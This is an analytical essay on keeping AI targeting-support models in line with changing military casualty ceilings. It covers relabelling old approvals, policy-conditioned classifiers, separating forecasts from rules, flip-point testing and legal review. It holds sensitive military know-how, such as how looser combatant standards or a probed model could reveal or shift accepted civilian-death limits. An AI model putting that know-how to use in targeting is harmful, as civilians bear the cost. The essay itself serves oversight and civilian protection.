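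An approval log can omit dissent when one commander makes the decision. If a lawyer objects and is overruled, the log shows an ordinary approval. Under the American procedure that let any one of seven decision-makers stop a strike, an objection from any of them would appear as a refusal. Objecting to a strike that the orders allow and a superior wants can damage a career, so it is stronger evidence of conviction than going along. A developer looking for moral judgement would learn more from the lawyer's written objection than from the logged approval.

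An approval far below the ceiling may only mean that the target stood in an empty field. An approval reveals more about the officer's judgement if the file shows that the forecast began at ten civilian casualties, the ceiling was fifteen, and the officer still waited two days for the neighbours to leave. The ceiling did not require that wait, although the duty of precaution may have. Patterns across many approvals could also help. If forecasts for approved strikes cluster just below the ceiling and rise whenever it does, officers may be treating the limit as the number of casualties they are free to cause, although analysts who lower their estimates to get a strike approved would produce the same pattern.

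Restraint can also be a mistake. An officer may refuse a strike out of fear of blame, and the fighters who survive may kill civilians the next day. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that their argument would be somewhat weaker if a machine could imitate human restraint, but they warn that such a machine might also copy the excessive force that people use out of fear, revenge or hatred. A developer who wanted only the humane examples would have to separate humane refusals from timid ones, which would require the moral standard that the log was supposed to provide.

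## How can a model be kept in line with the rules now in force?

A command can require its software to stay within the current casualty limit without deciding how many deaths any target is worth. Engineers have five main ways to make a model comply with the rules after they are revised.

| Remedy | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Record the date and rule with every label | The orders that applied to each case | The record alone changes no score |
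| Relabel old cases under the current rule | The original facts of each case | An old refusal may not show what the officer would do under a looser rule |
| Drop or discount old labels | A steady supply of new ones | An old rule may return after its labels have gone |
| Give the model the rule as an input | Examples under many different rules | The model may ignore the rule, or misapply one it hasn't seen |
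| Have the model estimate facts and let a separate rule decide | Reliable labels for facts | Old policy can enter through the facts |

### Keeping, correcting or discarding old labels

Recording the rule in force at each decision takes the least work of these steps, and it makes the others easier. The record needs more than a date, because an order can reach two units on different days. A useful record would also include the limit on expected civilian casualties, the method used to forecast them, the officer's authority, the standard of proof for identifying the target and the reason for any refusal. Staff know most of this at the time, but anyone reconstructing it three years later would have to work from secret orders.

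A revision can also change which labels are possible. Lu and colleagues, in their formal account of content moderation, attach a policy and a time to every label and allow a new policy to introduce labels that the old one lacked. Suppose an army's new orders distinguish "refused" from "sent to a general". If the old log records each decision only as a one or a zero, sorting it by date won't recover that distinction.

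When the ceiling on forecast deaths falls, a program can relabel old cases simply by comparing each forecast with the new ceiling. To apply period C's ceiling of three to the invented log, it would mark every case with a forecast above three as a refusal, including the 600 ten-death cases approved in period B. A model retrained on the relabelled log would score such cases at zero.

A higher ceiling is harder to apply to old cases. A refusal above the old ceiling doesn't show whether the officer thought the strike was justified, so a program can't just change it to an approval. Somebody with the right authority would have to judge the case again, perhaps long after the event. A new standard of proof creates a similar problem, because the reviewer needs the original evidence, not just the word "combatant" in the file.

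*Policy-as-Prompt*, a 2025 paper on moderation, notes that platforms often find it impractical to relabel old data when their guidelines change. *CoPE* (2025), one of two other moderation projects that reduced this work, describes using software to label the same posts under two versions of a policy, then having people review only the posts whose labels differ. With this method, people would have to check 800 of the invented log's 16,000 nominations if the ten-death cases are the only ones between the two ceilings.

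Pinterest's experts relabel a fixed reference set after each policy revision, according to *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026). They chart which labels changed, then test human moderators and AI systems against the new ones. A military could do the same with a few hundred old cases to check whether both its officers and its software were applying the new rules.

Deleting old labels updates the model faster than giving them less weight, but deleting the labels from period B would discard three-quarters of the invented log. Giving them less weight keeps more information, though the model changes slowly when staff have stopped proposing cases the rules now forbid.

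Deletion also causes trouble if the old rule comes back. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Recall or Relearn?*, studied a model that classifies new cases by consulting a set of labelled examples. Its weights never change, so engineers update it by changing the examples. In each of three artificial data streams, a second rule replaced the first, and the first later returned. A model that consulted only the most recent examples classified between 17 and 51 percent of cases correctly in the first five batches after the return. With stored examples from the first rule's earlier use, it classified at least 99 percent correctly.

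Discarding all the examples whenever the software detected a change gave 81 to 88 percent, because the model could relearn these simple rules from about 200 new cases. Other rules took more than 1,000 cases to relearn. Period C of the invented log might contain only five refusals of ten-death cases, which is little to relearn from, so period A's 100 refusals would be worth keeping.

The archive has to keep examples from different rules separate, though. In another test, Wu and colleagues shifted the boundaries between stored blocks by 200 rows, so that some blocks mixed examples from two rules. The stored examples had raised accuracy by 3.1 percentage points compared with starting afresh, but after the shift they lowered it by 3.7 points. A military could create the same mixture by getting the date of an order wrong. Militaries would do better to file superseded labels under the order that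 produced them, and keep them out of the current model's training data, than to delete them.

### Telling the model the rule

If engineers add the ceiling to every row of the invented log, the ten-death cases no longer contradict one another, because the refusals are marked with a ceiling of 3 and the approvals with a ceiling of 15. But those are the only ceilings in the log, and a decision tree commonly splits halfway between the values in its training data, which here is 9. If the government then sets a ceiling of 10, the tree treats it as 15 and puts forward cases with up to 15 expected deaths. If the government sets a ceiling of 8, the tree treats it as 3 and puts forward only cases with up to 3 expected deaths.

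A language model could read the current rules of engagement directly. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes two classifiers that label each text according to a written policy supplied with it. In one test they received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it was right under all of them. The larger classifier was correct on 46.3 percent of texts and the smaller one on 43.6 percent, compared with about 32 percent for the general models OpenAI made them from.

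Those figures are better than they look, because a classifier that judged each of five policies correctly 86 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right only 47 percent of the time. On an older moderation dataset, both classifiers had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 82.9 percent. OpenAI reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better than one that reads the policy. To train one, a military would need thousands of labels made under the current rule, which it may not have.

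A model can be fairly accurate overall even if its decisions depend little on the rule. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by showing models the same image under different policies. For instance, a medical policy might allow nudity in a teaching image that a family policy blocks. The paper's main score gives credit only when a model handles such a reversal correctly.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Score on reversals |
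|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4% | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.6% | 4.8 |
| The same Qwen model after special training | 78.1% | 72.1 |

The special training paired a policy that allowed an image with one that blocked it. This helped a great deal, but the model's ordinary accuracy on policies it hadn't seen in training was 70 percent, compared with 90 percent for people.

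Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, ran a similar test with text. They took messages that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the list, so the correct verdict became "safe". A small general model changed its verdict 64 percent of the time, or 82 percent if it reasoned step by step first. DynaGuard, a model built to read policies, changed its verdict only 36 percent of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that its specialised training had weakened its ability to follow the rules it is given.

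*SingGuard* (2026) also warns that putting a new policy in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will adapt to it. *CoPE* describes one response, which is to train a model on policies that contradict each other about identical content, so that it can be accurate only by reading the policy it has been given. A targeting developer could do this by showing a model the same building under ceilings of three, eight and fifteen. Newer and larger models would probably need less of this training, and a number is easier to follow than a policy on nudity. But checking whether a number exceeds a ceiling doesn't require a language model.

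### Separating the forecast from the ceiling

The remaining remedy leaves that comparison to ordinary software. For each case, the model estimates *c*, the number of civilians likely to die, and *s*, the probability that the target is a lawful one. The commander sets *T*, the ceiling in force, and *q*, the certainty that the orders require. The software then puts the case forward for the officer's approval only if

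*c* ≤ *T* and *s* ≥ *q*

If only the first condition fails, the software can send the case to someone with more authority, as the American procedure did with a "5 High". When the ceiling falls, only *T* has to change. Engineers trained neither estimate on approvals, so there are no old approvals to outweigh.

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an early version of this idea for armed robots in the late 2000s. His "ethical governor", named after the device that limits a steam engine's speed, sits between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the weapon. Programmers write the law of war and the rules of engagement into it as explicit constraints. The robot may fire only if no constraint forbids the attack and at least one requires it. Since the governor doesn't learn these constraints from past attacks, programmers can replace one without retraining anything. The governor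 still depends on the robot's sensors to identify who is in front of the robot.

Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, outline a fuller system. It combines learned components, which cope better with a complicated battlefield, with written legal tests that people can inspect. They want to show that programmers could express the legal steps of targeting, and make no claim about how well each component would work. Their test for proportionality is

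IH ÷ MA ≤ *p*

where IH is the expected harm to civilians, MA is the military advantage and *p* is the point at which harm becomes excessive. They leave each military to add its own policies on top. A casualty ceiling would be one such policy, with its own line: IH ≤ *T*.

Suppose *p* is 2 and an attack would kill ten civilians for an advantage of 4, on whatever scale the military uses. The ratio of deaths to advantage is 2.5, which is above *p*, so the attack fails the legal test even if the ceiling *T* rises from five to fifteen. If the advantage were 8, the ratio would be 1.25, so the attack would pass the legal test and *T* would decide whether it was refused. This design separates the two reasons for refusal, which are mixed together in an approval log.

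But the legal test is much weaker than the ceiling because it needs a number for military advantage. Whoever supplies that number controls the result, since doubling it doubles the deaths the test allows. When several options are lawful, Kwik and colleagues also have the system choose the one with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage, which can be the deadlier attack. An attack with nine deaths and an advantage of 20 (a ratio of 0.45) would beat one with two deaths and an advantage of 4 (0.5). A ceiling only compares an attack's expected deaths with the maximum allowed, so software can apply it reliably while a commander remains responsible for judging proportionality.

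Parts of this design already exist. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Palantir's tool for finding schools, hospitals and homes near a target always searches the global no-strike list, and that commanders can require several such searches before a strike. AI can add signs of civilians found in photographs, reports and social media, and a user confirms or rejects each one. One of the engineers told the magazine that a person should still make the decision under the law and the rules of engagement.

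Like a label, a setting can go out of date. Someone may forget to change *T*, or may change it on one server and not on another. Engineers could reduce this risk by giving every ceiling an order number and an expiry date. Once a ceiling expired, the software would stop making recommendations until someone entered the current order.

### How old policy gets into the facts

The main objection to this design is that *c* and *s* aren't pure facts. Suppose a strike on a house would kill two women, a child and two men besides the target. Under a strict standard of proof, analysts count all five as civilians, and with a ceiling of three the software holds the case back. If a looser standard lets them count the two men as fighters, the forecast falls to three civilian deaths and the case goes forward.

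A model trained on casualty records from the looser period would tend to make the second forecast even after the standard had tightened. That forecast would leave two men out of the count, even though the commander had set *T* correctly and the software had applied it correctly.

Assumptions about who is at home can have the same effect. The formula Israel used in 2023 would have predicted only a handful of people in the crowded house in Zeitoun. A model trained to reproduce such forecasts would keep predicting nearly empty buildings even after the command returned to watching each building before a strike.

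Engineers could train the model on counts of people instead of earlier forecasts. Militaries often don't make counts after strikes, and the counts they do make cover only buildings that were struck and depend on who was classed as a fighter. Counting the people who enter and leave ordinary buildings would avoid some of these problems because it doesn't require a strike.

Developers could record simple facts about a target and apply the definition of a combatant afterwards. Song and colleagues built their image labels this way. Three AI models noted whether an image contained, say, a real weapon or a medical setting, and a program used the majority's answers to determine whether each policy allowed the image. All three models agreed on 97.5 percent of the details, although models with similar training may share mistakes. A military could similarly record "carried a rifle" or "appears in a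 database of suspected militants" and use its current orders to determine how much each fact counts, though someone would still have to decide who goes into the database.

People also answer questions of fact differently when they are judging whether someone broke a rule. For *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues wrote short codes for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments, each banning three features. They collected judgments on 2,000 pictures or texts per code. For each item, 20 people who had not seen the code said whether the features were present, and another 20 read the code and said whether the item broke it.

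Any item with one of the features broke the code, so the two sets of answers should have matched. But people found violations less often than they found the features. The average gap was below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Models trained on the factual answers reported too many violations. Their accuracy fell as much as it did when errors were added to 20 to 40 percent of the training labels.

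Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a "yes" could harm someone. An annotator who marks "armed man" in a video without knowing what the label is for may therefore say yes more readily than an analyst who knows that the label exposes the man to attack. Software that relied on the annotator's labels would then find too many targets. If the question were instead whether civilians are present, the same readiness to say yes would make the software more cautious.

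The participants were online workers judging lunches and dogs, so the size of the gap may be quite different for trained analysts. The researchers leave open which way of judging is correct. They conclude that people's judgements about a rule can't be neatly divided into finding facts and applying the rule. This is a serious problem for vague terms such as "large dog" or "combatant", but it hardly affects comparisons between numbers, such as ten and three.

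Briefing the annotators may not close the gap, which remained when the researchers told people what setting the items were for, such as an office or a school. They recommend at least testing a model against direct judgements about the rule. For a targeting model, that would mean comparing its estimates of status with the conclusions of analysts who know the current standard of proof and the consequences of meeting it.

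### Finding the flip point

A tester can check a model's effective ceiling without seeing its training data. The tester takes one case and raises the forecast of civilian deaths by one at a time, keeping everything else the same. The flip point is the highest forecast at which the software still puts the case forward, and it should equal the current ceiling. For models based on the invented log, with a current ceiling of three, the results would be as follows.

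| Model | Flip point |
|---|---|
| Pooled approvals, cut-off of 50 percent | 15 |
| Pooled approvals, cut-off of 80 percent | 3 |
| Period C only, after staff stopped proposing forbidden cases | None, because it approves everything |
| Separate rule with *T* = 3 | 3 |

The pooled model with the higher cut-off passes, but it would fail if someone lowered the cut-off to get a longer list, so testers should also look at its scores. The score drops from 100 to 75 percent above three deaths and to zero above fifteen, which suggests that two ceilings shaped the labels. If the software has a setting for the ceiling, testers should also change it to eight and to fifteen and check that the model's answer flips at the new ceiling each time.

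Testing one case isn't enough, because if a model has learned to associate the north with period B, its answer might flip at a forecast of fifteen for a northern building and three for a southern one. Testers would need to repeat the test for different places, kinds of target and report forms. They should also try every forecast in the range, because a learned score can fall and then rise again.

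The test can mislead if other features correlate with the forecast. Suppose a model has learned to reject large apartment blocks, which usually have high forecasts. If a tester takes a small house and raises only its forecast to ten deaths, the model may still put it forward because the house otherwise looks low-risk. The tester would have found a real weakness, but wouldn't know how the model treats typical ten-death cases. A second set of cases, in which the building and the forecast change together in realistic ways, would help show this.

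With the separate rule, the model produces the forecast, so testers have to check both the rule and the forecast. They can find where the rule's decision changes in minutes by entering numbers directly into it. They then have to check the model's forecasts against buildings where someone has counted the people, which may take months.

Good test cases can be written without using past strike approvals. *NormWorlds-CF* (2026) describes a way to test language models in which a program, rather than an AI judge, derives the right answer from stated facts and formal rules. Testers can then change a fact or a rule and know exactly how the answer should change. A casualty ceiling is about the easiest rule to test this way, and proportionality is about the hardest. A model that changes its answer at the correct ceiling may still propose a strike whose three expected deaths would be excessive.

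The test should also include the officer who uses the software. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey argue that evaluators should study the model together with its data, its users, the command structure and the pace of work. In an exercise, evaluators could slip ten-death cases into an officer's queue and record how many the officer approves. If the software marks them "above ceiling" and the officer approves them anyway, retraining the model won't prevent those approvals.

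### Who has to act when the rules change?

Lawyers review a weapon when it is new, but a change in the rules of engagement may not prompt them to review it again. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol requires parties to determine whether the law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The United States hasn't joined the protocol, but it reviews weapons under its own policy. Guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross extends the duty to weapons that a military modifies after an earlier review. Retraining a model could count as such a modification, but lowering a casualty ceiling doesn't change the model, so the military might see no reason for a new review. Lawyers also disagree about whether Article 36 covers software that only advises people.

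There is still a good argument for reviewing a model again when the rules change. Kwik and colleagues point out that lawyers review a weapon for its expected use. A missile too inaccurate to fire near a city might pass if its users planned to fire it only where there were no civilians. By the same reasoning, a review of a targeting model depends on how its users plan to use it. If the review assumed that a general would check every strike expected to cause more than three deaths, that assumption no longer holds once new orders let a duty officer approve strikes expected to cause fifteen.

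The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so it largely excludes software that proposes targets to people. *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a House plan to extend the directive to AI used to plan operations, develop targets, choose weapons and recommend attacks. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supported oversight but worried that Congress would be slow to loosen restrictions as the technology improved.

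Bills that senators introduced in May and June 2026 would go further. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares several of them. Mark Kelly's bill would make the Pentagon keep records of targeting decisions. Adam Schiff's would require tests in realistic settings with civilians present, and would make a named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. Elissa Slotkin's would let the defense secretary waive its ban on certain autonomous weapons only if their error rate was no higher than a human operator's. A targeting model could meet that standard and still apply an old rule, because a low error rate can hide the problem, as the pooled model's high accuracy does.

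Section 1647 of the Senate's annual defence bill draws on these proposals and covers AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons. It would require realistic testing, an updated legal review before a system enters service, and a central record of failures. According to Just Security, the senators' proposals give little guidance on what information the military must keep to reconstruct a decision. One obvious item would be the ceiling in force on the day of the decision. None of the provisions Just Security describes would specifically require a new test when the rules of engagement change. As of July 2026, the two chambers still had to agree on a joint text, which they usually vote on in December or January.

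*Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) covers what legislators should ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. To address changing rules, a legislator could ask who last measured each model's flip point and which order they measured it against.

In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. The moratorium would last until states could ensure, among other things, that the systems rely on suitable data, that people can trace how they reach their results and that users have time to think. The organisation warns that data from one war may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another. Data from one policy period may likewise be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another period of the same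 war.

A moratorium would keep outdated models out of targeting decisions. It might also take away tools that help officers notice civilians, depending on what counts as the "basis" for a decision. Shoker and Dorsey's narrower request is that states prove before deployment that a system can operate within the law. They note that AI companies' own safety tests don't normally cover the law of war or military decision support, so a military can't use those tests in place of its own.

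The Pentagon's own evaluators have had less capacity for this since the staff cuts at its civilian protection center. The Pentagon claims that an AI assistant the center developed cut the time to validate information about civilians by 97 percent in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey object that saving time isn't the same as being accurate. A system that separates facts from rules depends heavily on that information, so a quick but careless check would weaken it at its most vulnerable point.

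The contractor who built the model may be unable to run the test, because an engineer without the right clearance can't compare a flip point with a secret ceiling. If the ceiling is a separate rule, the contractor can show that the software applies made-up ceilings of two, seven and twenty, and a cleared officer can then enter the real one and repeat the test. The work can't be divided this way when the model is trained on approvals. Such a model also creates a security problem, because anyone who obtained a copy could raise the forecast one death at a time until the output flipped, and so learn roughly how many civilian deaths the army had been willing to accept.
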